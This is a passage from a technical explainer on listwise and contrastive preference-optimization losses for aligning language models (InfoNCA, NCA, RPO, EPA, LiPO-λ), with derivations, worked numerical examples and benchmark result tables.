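$$P(i \text{ is real} \mid x_1, \dots, x_K) = \frac{p(x_i)/p_n(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j)/p_n(x_j)}$$

Z cancels because it appears in every term of this fraction, so a model trained with InfoNCE learns only how probable the items are relative to each other. InfoNCE is best known for training models to match related items. OpenAI's CLIP, for instance, learned to pick out each image's caption from among the captions of other images.

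Both methods depend on a suitable noise distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of the many-way loss estimates an average over the model's distribution by reweighting noise samples. The estimate is poor if the noise distribution rarely produces items that have high probability under the model.

### InfoNCA: finding the optimal policy's response

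InfoNCA applies the many-way version to responses. The optimal policy π* takes the place of the real data, and the reference model that of the noise. Suppose a list of K responses contains one from π*, at a random position, and K − 1 from π_ref. If the response from π* is at position i, the probability of the list is

$$\pi^*(y_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)} \prod_{j=1}^{K} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j)$$

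The product on the right is the same for every position. By Bayes' rule, the chance that response i came from the optimal policy is therefore its ratio π*/π_ref divided by the sum of these ratios. In the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, the ratio is exp(r/α)/Z(x), where α, the reward temperature, is the price of moving away from the reference. Z(x) cancels again, leaving

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)}$$

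The probability depends only on the rewards. The policy's estimate of it is a softmax of the implicit rewards s, and training fits this estimate to the reward-based probability.

As in RSO, no samples from the optimal policy are available before training. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that all K responses come from the reference model and weight each by its ratio exp(r/α)/Z(x). They estimate Z(x) as the average of exp(r/α) over the K responses, which turns the weights into the soft labels q:

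$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

This loss is the cross-entropy between the soft labels and the policy's predictions. It is lowest when the implicit rewards equal r/α plus any constant. Its minimum is the entropy of the labels, not zero as Chen and colleagues write.

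DPO is a special case. With two responses and α close to zero, the better response has a soft label of 1 and the worse one a label of 0, so the loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\exp(s_w) + \exp(s_l)} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

With more than two responses and α close to zero, InfoNCA contrasts one winner with all the others, which makes it equal to the first term of the Plackett–Luce loss. Later work used this form with many more negatives.

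At a higher temperature, the size of the reward gap matters. In the four-response example, B's label is 0.05 above C's. With α = 0.25, B's implicit reward should lead C's by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, which is its current lead. If the model were trained on this pair alone, InfoNCA would leave both scores unchanged, whereas DPO would keep pushing them apart.

### NCA: one response at a time

NCA uses the original two-way form of NCE. It considers a single response that is equally likely to come from the optimal policy or the reference model. The chance that it came from the optimal policy is

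$$P(\pi^* \mid y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\exp(r/\alpha)}{Z(x) + \exp(r/\alpha)}$$

Here Z(x) does not cancel, because there is no second response to compare with. Chen and colleagues absorb it into the score, so the policy's prediction is simply σ(s). With the same weighting and the same estimate of Z(x) as before, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[\, q_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-s_i) \Big]$$

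The first term pushes every score up, most strongly for responses with high rewards. The second pushes every score down with the same weight of 1/K. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, a response's score rises if its soft label exceeds 1/K and falls if the label is below 1/K. The two terms balance when s_i = log(K q_i). The best response on the list always has a soft label of at least 1/K, so its target score is at least zero, and at the optimum the policy gives it at least as much probability as the reference model does.

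For a preference pair with α near zero, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(s_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-s_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-s_l)$$

The preferred response now has a fixed target score of log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the policy would make the preferred response 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as under the reference model and then stop. The rejected response's score keeps falling without limit.

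### Relative and absolute likelihood

The table applies both losses to the four-response example with α = 0.25. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Response | Soft label | Policy's softmax | InfoNCA gradient | NCA gradient | Implicit reward now | NCA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.23 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.0 | −0.28 |
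| C | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.8 | −0.48 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.5 | −2.28 |

Apart from rounding, the InfoNCA gradients add up to zero, since each is the difference between two probabilities and both sets of probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, as it does with DPO. The NCA gradients add up to 0.25, a net downward push on the scores, because B, C and D are all well above their targets.

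Now suppose all four log-likelihoods fall by 20, which lowers every implicit reward by 2. InfoNCA's loss stays at 1.36 and its gradients do not change. NCA's loss rises from 1.42 to 1.83, and its gradients become −0.47, −0.07, −0.06 and −0.005. All four scores are now too low, so training raises them, A's the most.

The likelihoods of preferred responses often fall during DPO training. Two responses to the same prompt share many words and much of the network's computation, so an update that makes the worse one less likely can also make the better one less likely. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that for DPO and similar losses on score differences, adding a small amount of evidence that y is better than z never narrows y's lead over z, but this guarantee does not extend to y's own score. In the paper's experiments with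 six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a training step sometimes lowered the chosen response's score or raised the rejected one's. NCA falls outside this class of losses because it scores each response separately.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in training. The likelihood of preferred responses fell with DPO and InfoNCA but rose with NCA.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, all rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 judges a model's answers to be better than a baseline model's. Human raters also compared answers to the MT-Bench questions with those of the DPO model. KTO, one of the baselines, learns from responses labeled individually as good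 or bad.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | 85.20% | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93% | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62% | – |
| DPO, best and one random response | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best paired with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

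InfoNCA had the highest score on both automatic benchmarks. NCA beat DPO on MT-Bench and with the human raters, but not on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that making more pairs for DPO is a worse way to use the extra responses. The human ratings don't support this for the DPO version that pairs the best response with each of the others, since it did slightly better than InfoNCA. But with so few questions, differences of one or two points mean little.

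The DPO entry also has the name of the public Zephyr model, so it may have been trained differently from the models using the new losses. A better-controlled comparison always kept the best response and varied the number of worse ones. Going from two to four responses in total brought small gains for both losses on both benchmarks. InfoNCA's MT-Bench score rose from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. On AlpacaEval, InfoNCA rose from 90.7 to 92.4 percent and NCA from 89.9 to 90.3 percent.

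It is less clear that the reward values contributed much. The default temperature was α = 0.01. If GPT-4's ratings entered the loss on their original scale, a response rated a tenth of a point above another would get a soft label about 22,000 times as large. Even if the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a lead of half a point on the original scale would make the label 148 times as large. Except when ratings were tied or nearly tied, InfoNCA therefore learned from one winner and three losers, much like an extended DPO. Performance was also less sensitive to α than to β, which suggests reward gaps were not decisive.

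GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the automatic grades. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the evaluation would match the training goal, but a model can therefore score higher by learning GPT-4's preferences. The human ratings, which partly guard against this, favored both new losses over DPO, though on the same small set of questions.

The reference model mattered much more than the choice of loss. When Chen and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with β times the raw log-likelihood, InfoNCA's MT-Bench score fell to 4.65 and NCA's to 5.82, both below the SFT model. Adding a fine-tuning term raised the scores to 7.15 and 6.88. As with BRIO, a loss without a reference model needed a separate term to preserve the model's ability to write.

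### Results on reasoning

In their mathematics and coding experiments, Chen and colleagues trained on preference pairs, mainly to compare NCA with DPO. They combined UltraFeedback with UltraInteract, which contains 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The benchmarks have verifiable answers, so these results don't depend on GPT-4 as a judge. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks and some of the individual scores.

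| Model | Training | Average | GSM-Plus | MATH | HumanEval | SVAMP | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | before | 24.5 | 28.5 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 35.8 |
| | DPO | 25.5 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 | 34.1 | 46.1 |
| | NCA | 35.7 | 32.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | before | 56.3 | 57.6 | 40.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| | DPO | 50.1 | 55.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| | NCA | 57.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 86.8 | 86.9 |

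On the larger model, DPO lost 6.2 points and NCA gained 1.6. On the 7B model, NCA gained 11.2 points, but 86 percent of that gain came from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple arithmetic word problems.

Another difference is that the larger model had already been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions, while the 7B model was a general chat model. NCA raises the absolute likelihood of preferred responses, so it may have taught the smaller model these solutions much as fine-tuning would have. The small gain on the larger model fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues did not report results for DPO with an added fine-tuning term, which would have been a useful comparison.

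"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" attributes NCA's advantage to the rising likelihood of correct solutions. This is plausible because the preferred response in mathematics is often the right answer rather than just the better of two acceptable ones. The paper suggests that DPO may be more suitable for general instructions, where many answers are acceptable.

### Candidates from other models

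The derivations assume that the candidates come from the reference model. UltraFeedback's responses come from various other models, and four per prompt is a small sample for estimating the normalizer.

InfoNCA is fairly robust to both problems. Its loss is lowest when the differences in implicit reward equal the differences in explicit reward divided by α, whatever the source of the list. As with DPO, the source therefore matters only because real policies and datasets are limited.

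NCA is more sensitive to the choice of candidate responses because its targets depend on the estimated normalizer. In the four-response example, the target for A is 0.92. If the other three responses were as good as A, its target would be 0, and training would push A back toward its reference probability. If they were all as bad as D, the target would be 1.27. A's reward and the reference model are the same in each case. If models stronger than the reference model wrote the candidates, the estimate of Z(x) tends to be too high and the targets too low. With K responses, a target also cannot exceed log K, however high the response's reward.

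The implicit reward causes a further mismatch. NCA's derivation defines the score s as log(π/π_ref), which means β = 1, while the experiments used β = 0.01 on UltraFeedback and 0.1 for reasoning. Under NCA's ideal solution, exp(s) averages 1 over samples from the reference model. With β below 1, only the reference model meets this condition, so no trained policy can reach every target. For InfoNCA, a small β only weakens the KL penalty, whose effective coefficient becomes αβ. NCA is therefore better understood as a practical loss with a useful anchor than as an exact way to recover the optimal policy.

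### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA reached nearly the same loss from a different direction. It introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) in 2024 while training its Nemotron-4 340B model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, then extended the method to lists and to online training. RPO minimizes a distance between the policy's implicit rewards and the rewards of a separate model, multiplied by a constant η. For a list, one version of this distance is the KL divergence between two softmax distributions:

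$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \,(\log q_i - \log p_i), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(\eta r), \quad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$$

With η = 1/α, this is InfoNCA minus the entropy of the soft labels. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so the two losses have the same gradients. In the four-response example, the loss is 1.36 − 0.99 = 0.37, and it reaches zero when the policy fits the rewards. DPO is the case of two responses with an infinite reward gap.

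A second version uses squared distances. The normalizer cancels in the softmax version, but the squared version removes it by subtracting the average of the other responses' scores from each score. The two versions treat bad responses very differently. In the example, with η = 4, the squared loss lowers D nearly three times as strongly as B or C, because D's score is furthest above the value its reward implies. The softmax loss lowers D the least, because D already has little probability.

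Sun and colleagues tested these losses under conditions much closer to the theory. Their Llama 3 SFT models wrote the training responses, and one large reward model provided both the rewards and the final evaluation, so the experiment measures how well each loss optimizes for that reward model. They preferred this evaluation to MT-Bench, whose scores fluctuated too much during training to distinguish between two datasets. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on the AlpacaEval prompts, with 95 percent confidence intervals over three runs for the 8B model.

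| Loss | Responses per prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, offline | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 82.2% |
| RPO, softmax | 2, offline | 72.8 ± 0.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO, softmax | 4, offline | 72.3 ± 0.3% | 81.0% |
| RPO, squared | 2, offline | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 73.7% |
| RPO, squared | 4, offline | 63.8 ± 1.1% | 73.4% |
| RPO, softmax | 4, online | 77.9 ± 1.0% | 85.5% |
| RPO, squared | 4, online | 74.8 ± 1.1% | 76.1% |

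Going from two to four responses made no clear difference, and softmax RPO did about as well as DPO. This weakens the case that InfoNCA's gains on UltraFeedback came from using more responses and explicit rewards. Liu, Qin and colleagues also got a poor result from a softmax loss in *LiPO*. The findings may still be compatible, because UltraFeedback's four responses come from different models and probably vary more than four samples from one SFT model do.

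Training on new samples from the current policy helped more than adding responses, but only with direct access to the judge. When Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference data and used it in place of the judge, the online softmax version won only 58.5 percent of comparisons with the 8B model and 52.2 percent with the 70B model. The new reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell.

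### Mismatched responses as negatives

InfoNCA compares only the responses on one list, although Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, argue that losses based on such small comparisons can have many solutions. If a response never appears in the data, for example, no comparison limits its implicit reward. They instead model the chance that people would prefer a response to all others:

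$$P(y \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y'))}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts. Hong and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood then has a unique solution, in which the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant. As with other energy-based models, nobody can compute the sum, so they approximate it with two kinds of negative example. A strong negative is the rejected response to the same prompt. Weak negatives are responses to other prompts in the training batch, which are plainly wrong for this prompt and cost nothing to collect. With y_w for the preferred response, the loss, called energy preference alignment (EPA), is

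$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EPA}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(x,y_w))}{\exp(s(x,y_w)) + \sum_{\text{strong}} \exp(s(x,y)) + \sum_{\text{weak}} \exp(s(x,y))}$$

With one strong negative and no weak negatives, this loss is the same as DPO's. Hong and colleagues report that after DPO training, the implicit rewards of mismatched responses were not much lower than those of rejected responses, even though nobody would prefer a mismatched response. EPA beat DPO on the benchmarks they used, and they describe InfoNCA as an ablation of EPA that performs worse.

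Weak negatives also limit the drift in absolute likelihood. With A and D from the example and two weak negatives whose implicit rewards are zero, the EPA loss is 0.95. If the log-likelihoods of A and D both fell by 20 while those of the weak negatives did not change, the EPA loss would rise to 2.34, whereas the DPO loss would stay the same. The protection is only partial, because the EPA loss would also stay the same if all four log-likelihoods fell by the same amount.

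### Importance-sampled negatives

Choosing negatives resembles a standard problem in importance sampling, which estimates a sum from a limited number of samples by weighting each one to correct for how often it appears. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) treats rejected responses as such samples for estimating the normalizer. On this view, DPO estimates the sum from two responses, the preferred one and one negative. The paper proposes replacing randomly chosen negatives with a sampling strategy that builds on contrastive divergence, an older method for energy-based models that takes negatives from near the model's own distribution.

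*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images, using wrong images rather than wrong answers as negatives. The loss trains the model to give a correct answer more probability, relative to the reference model, with the matching image than with any of three others. A softmax combines the three comparisons, and the gradient divides each negative's weight by the probability of sampling that image.

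The method selects negative images that differ from the correct one in distinct ways, such as object, color or layout. It chooses them greedily instead of sampling from a known distribution, so the importance weights can't correct exactly for the choice. With selected images, training improved a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model by an average of 30.1 percent across five benchmarks, compared with 22.2 percent with random images. Ordinary DPO on text pairs, without negative images, improved it by 21.1 percent, so most of the gain over DPO came from how the images were chosen.

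## Learning to rank applied to alignment: LiPO, 2024

Search engineers had compared pairwise and listwise losses for years before alignment researchers did. In February 2024, Liu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed listwise preference optimization (LiPO), a framework for using those losses to train a language model. They tested seven losses on the same data and recommended one, LiPO-λ, which weights each pair of responses by how much swapping them would change a ranking metric.

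### One score, seven losses

Each training example in LiPO consists of a prompt, K responses, and a label ψ between 0 and 1 for each response. Each response's ranking score is its implicit reward s. Training can minimize any function of the labels and scores, including existing learning-to-rank losses. The last column gives the value of each loss for the four-response example. These values are on different scales, so a lower value doesn't mean a better loss.

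| Loss | Formula | Alignment method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_i (\psi_i - s_i)^2$ | none | 0.74 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | $-\sum_i [\psi_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-\psi_i)\log \sigma(-s_i)]$ | none | 2.49 |
| Pairwise hinge | $\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \max(0,\; 1-(s_i-s_j))$ | normalized SLiC | 3.60 |
| Pairwise logistic | $\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | DPO | 3.18 |
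| ListMLE | $-\sum_k \log \big(e^{s_k} / \sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_j}\big)$ | listwise DPO | 2.43 |
| Softmax | $-\sum_i \frac{\psi_i}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \big(e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}\big)$ | similar to InfoNCA | 1.30 |
| Lambda loss | $\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | LiPO-λ | 0.31 |

The first two losses are pointwise. With two responses, the pairwise losses are exactly the DPO loss and the normalized hinge loss from RSO. With longer lists, they are summed over all pairs.

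ListMLE, a ranking loss from 2008, is the Plackett–Luce loss with the responses numbered from best to worst. Liu and colleagues also call it PRO, although it lacks PRO's score and temperatures. According to *Ranking Losses*, in the documentation for Rax, the software library Liu and colleagues used, developers should give ListMLE a random key when labels are equal so that the library breaks ties at random. The pairwise losses skip tied pairs.

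Liu and colleagues argue that pairwise losses ignore a pair's place in the list, and that both DPO and ListMLE ignore the label values. With either of these two losses, a list labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 has the same effect on training as one labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order in the second list is close to a guess.

### Discounted cumulative gain

LiPO-λ takes both the list and the label values into account through discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results:

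$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1, \qquad D(\tau_i) = \log_2(1 + \tau_i)$$

The gain G measures how good an item is, and τ is its position when the model sorts the list by score. The discount D reduces the value of items further down, since users are less likely to read them. An item counts for its full gain in first place, 63 percent of it in second, 50 percent in third and 43 percent in fourth. DCG is the sum of these discounted gains, and NDCG divides it by the DCG of the best possible order.

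In the four-response example, the gains are 0.87 for A, 0.52 for B, 0.46 for C and 0.07 for D. The implicit rewards give the order B, C, A, D, with a DCG of 1.27. The correct order would have a DCG of 1.45, so NDCG is 0.87.

The exponential gain has much less effect in LiPO than in web search. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) uses labels from 0 to 4, which give gains from 0 to 15, so one excellent page (label 4) counts as much as five fairly good ones (label 2). LiPO's labels are between 0 and 1, where the gain is much closer to the label. A label of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.41.

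DCG also differs from the number of misordered pairs, which the pairwise logistic loss roughly minimizes. Burges illustrates this with a search that has only two relevant pages, one at the top and the other far down the list. If they are in positions 1 and 15, there are 13 misordered pairs. Moving them to positions 4 and 10 reduces that number to 11, but the first page a user sees is now irrelevant. With a gain of 1 for each relevant page, DCG falls from 1.25 to 0.72.

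### Lambda weights

Gradient descent can't maximize DCG directly. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) pointed out that ranking metrics depend on the scores only through the sorted order. A small change in a score usually leaves the order and the metric unchanged, so the gradient is zero except where two items change places, and there the metric jumps.

Their method, LambdaRank, keeps the gradient of the pairwise logistic loss but multiplies it by the amount the metric would change if the two items swapped places. LiPO-λ uses the same idea, with the weight

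$$\Delta_{ij} = \lvert G_i - G_j \rvert \cdot \left\lvert \frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)} \right\rvert$$

The first factor is large when the two responses differ a lot in quality. The second is large when they are far apart in the policy's current ranking, especially if one is near the top. The ranking comes from the policy's scores, so the weights change during training even though the labels stay fixed. Each update treats the current weights as constants. Changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies all the weights by the same number.

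| Pair, better first | Gap in gain | Current positions | Gap in discount factor | Weight | DPO loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.350 | 3 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.974 | 0.171 |
| A over C | 0.402 | 3 and 2 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.854 | 0.045 |
| A over D | 0.794 | 3 and 4 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.313 | 0.017 |
| B over C | 0.052 | 1 and 2 | 0.369 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.011 |
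| B over D | 0.444 | 1 and 4 | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.201 | 0.051 |
| C over D | 0.392 | 2 and 4 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.241 | 0.019 |

The near-tie between B and C has almost no weight, although the two responses hold the top positions. Its share of the total loss falls from 19 percent under DPO to 4 percent with lambda weights. These weights limit the effect of labeling errors only when the gap between the labels is small, so a ranking model that is confidently wrong can still harm training.

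A over D has a low weight, even though they are the best and worst responses in the list, because the policy currently places them third and fourth, where a swap would hardly affect DCG. B over D has the largest weight because a swap would put the worst response first, but it contributes only 16 percent of the loss because the policy already orders that pair correctly by a wide margin. More than half of the loss comes from A over B, and swapping just those two would recover 96 percent of the missing DCG.

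The lambda loss raises A with a weight of 0.154 and lowers B, C and D with weights of 0.054, 0.022 and 0.078. Scaled to give A the same weight as in DPO, the weights for A, B, C and D are +1.47, −0.52, −0.21 and −0.74, compared with +1.47, +0.01, −0.81 and −0.67 in DPO. Unlike DPO, LiPO-λ pushes B down more than C because B ranks first, where A should be.

If training produces the correct order, the weight on the pair A over D rises from 0.055 to 0.452, the largest of any pair in the list, because swapping the two would exchange first and last place. With only two responses, the discount gap is always 0.369, whichever is ahead. LiPO-λ then becomes DPO with each pair weighted by its gap in gain, so a pair's weight depends on the rest of the list only when there are three or more responses.

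The scores are implicit rewards, so the top-ranked response isn't necessarily the most probable one. In the example, D ranks last although the policy is still most likely to write it. At the start of training, all the scores are zero, and Rax by default leaves tied items in their stored order, so the first weights are arbitrary.

### Does the loss maximize DCG?

Liu and colleagues write that their loss can optimize DCG, but the original evidence for this was empirical. Burges describes how he and his colleagues trained a search model with LambdaRank, then changed one parameter at a time and checked whether NDCG fell. They also proposed moving the parameters in random directions. If NDCG falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of directions would improve it. Even then, the model would only be near a local maximum on its training queries.

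The LambdaLoss framework gave LambdaRank a theoretical justification in 2018. *LambdaRankIC* (2026), which adapts LambdaRank to financial prediction, summarizes the result as showing that LambdaRank minimizes a loose upper bound on the shortfall in NDCG. Lowering the bound makes a good ranking more likely but doesn't necessarily improve NDCG at every step.

The 2018 framework also introduced a different weight, which Rax offers alongside the original. It replaces the discount gap with one that depends only on how many positions separate the two items:

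$$\Delta^{(2)}_{ij} = \lvert G_i - G_j \rvert \cdot \left\lvert \frac{1}{D(d)} - \frac{1}{D(d+1)} \right\rvert, \qquad d = \lvert \tau_i - \tau_j \rvert$$

This version gives more weight to pairs that are neighbors in the current order. In the example, A over D would have the largest weight, at 0.293, and B over D would fall from first to fifth, at 0.031. Liu and colleagues name LambdaLoss as the basis of their method, but their formula uses the 2006 weights. The two versions weight pairs so differently that results for one may not apply to the other. Later alignment methods replace the sorted positions with smooth approximations, which makes the metric itself differentiable.

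### The main experiment

The setup followed RSO, with a 770-million-parameter T5 policy, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, and the TL;DR and HH helpfulness tasks. The SFT model generated eight responses to each prompt. The ranking model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The labels measure quality only relative to the other responses in the list, so eight poor responses can have the same labels as eight excellent ones.

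All losses used the same lists and β = 0.05, and the pairwise losses used every pair. The table shows win rates against the reference response, judged by the ranking model and by PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L judged each comparison eight times, four of them with the two responses in reverse order.

| Loss | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2-L | HH, ranking model | HH, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.43% | 39.94% | 57.55% | 21.97% |
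| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 64.14% | 49.28% | 71.35% | 25.72% |
| Softmax | 75.40% | 58.60% | 73.21% | 28.87% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| ListMLE | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

LiPO-λ came first in every column. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it led DPO by 3.1 points on HH, where the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. On TL;DR it led by 1.2 points, but the intervals overlap because each extends more than one point in either direction. ListMLE did no better than DPO on either task, so using the whole list in one loss wasn't enough to improve on a pairwise loss.

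As in RSO, the ranking model also selected the checkpoints and provided one of the two evaluations. LiPO-λ might exploit this model's errors more than DPO does, because it uses the label values as well as their order, but the results don't clearly show this. On TL;DR, its lead over DPO was larger according to the ranking model (2.1 points) than according to PaLM 2-L (1.2), while on HH it was smaller (1.5 versus 3.1).

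### Why the pointwise and softmax losses did badly

Liu and colleagues conclude from the pointwise results that label values are not enough without comparisons between responses. The squared error probably also did poorly because of its targets. It trains each implicit reward to equal its label, which is never negative. With β = 0.05, a label of 0.5 would require the policy to make a response about 22,000 times as probable as the SFT model does. The SFT model wrote all the responses, and probabilities must add up to one, so typical responses can't all become that much more probable. Sigmoid cross-entropy has a target of zero for a label of 0.5 and negative targets for lower labels, which may be why it did much better than the squared error.

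The softmax loss is a weak test of InfoNCA because it divides each label by the sum of the labels instead of using exponentials. If the ranking model's two win probabilities for each pair add up to one, eight labels add up to 4, and a response that is certain to beat all the others gets a target probability of only 0.23, compared with 0.125 for an even split. The loss therefore trains the model toward only small differences between good and average responses.

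Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that softmax works best when few items have high labels, as with clicks on search results. InfoNCA at a low temperature also gives few items high labels. This may help explain why Sun and colleagues, who also used exponential labels, found a softmax loss about as good as DPO.

### List length and the two parts of the weight

On TL;DR, Liu and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt. Most losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably with longer lists. They conclude that LiPO-λ makes better use of the information in a list. But longer lists also provide more training text, and each label is averaged over more comparisons. More accurate labels should help LiPO-λ most because it uses their exact values, so part of its gain may come from better labels.

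LiPO also tested the two factors in the weight separately. One version used only the gap in gain, another used only the gap in discount, and a third gave every pair the same weight, which is DPO. The full weight worked best on both datasets. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come only from giving less weight to near-ties, since the gain-only version already does that.

### A larger policy and human raters

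LiPO-λ's advantage was smaller or less certain with an 11-billion-parameter policy. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it won 83.8 percent of comparisons on TL;DR, compared with 82.4 percent for DPO and 82.0 percent for ListMLE. On HH, the win rates were 69.8, 68.8 and 68.8 percent, respectively. The confidence intervals for LiPO-λ and DPO overlap on both tasks, and the lead on HH is a third of what it was with the small policy.

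In a human evaluation like RSO's, raters saw three responses to each prompt, one from each method. They chose the best response and rated the quality of each from 1 to 5.

| Task and policy | | DPO | ListMLE | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770M | chosen | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| | quality | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| HH, 770M | chosen | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| | quality | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| TL;DR, 11B | chosen | 25% | 19% | 27% |
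| | quality | 3.86 | 3.81 | 3.90 |

The best evidence for LiPO-λ is the small policy's result on TL;DR, where raters independent of the ranking model preferred LiPO-λ twice as often as DPO. Their quality scores differed by only 0.17 points, but choosing a single best response can turn a slight, consistent difference into a large gap in votes. With the 11B policy, the lead over DPO shrank to two percentage points.

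The human and PaLM 2-L evaluations also differed on where LiPO-λ helped most, with the larger gain on TL;DR in the human evaluation and on HH in the PaLM 2-L one. People compared the three policies' responses directly, whereas PaLM 2-L compared each response with a reference, so its evaluation could miss differences between two summaries that both beat the reference.

### Human rankings without scores

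Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations in which volunteers ranked the responses. They used 2,600 English prompts with exactly three ranked responses and turned the ranks into labels by counting wins. Every list therefore has the same labels, about 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, and the gaps between them contain no information about how much better one response is than another. Any advantage of LiPO-λ must come from the fixed shape of its weights or from the policy's current ranking of the responses.

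PaLM 2-L picked the 770M policy as the winner in 27.10 percent of comparisons when it was trained with LiPO-λ, 25.48 percent with DPO and 23.54 percent with ListMLE. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is about two and a half prompts, if a tie counts as half a win. That is far too small to show that LiPO-λ works better on human rankings.

### Labeling cost and fresh samples

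If the ranking model labels a list by comparing every response with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length. Eight responses require 64 comparisons if the model sees each pair in both orders and also compares each response with itself, or 28 if it sees each pair only once. For 64 responses, the numbers are 4,096 and 2,016. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the labels from only some of the comparisons. Developers run the comparisons once, before training, but they would have to keep running new ones if the policy kept generating new lists, which LiPO did not test.

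Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared ranking losses in that setting in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. Their policies generated new responses to UltraFeedback prompts in each of three training rounds. The loss they call LambdaRank leaves out the lambda weights, so it is the same as DPO on all pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

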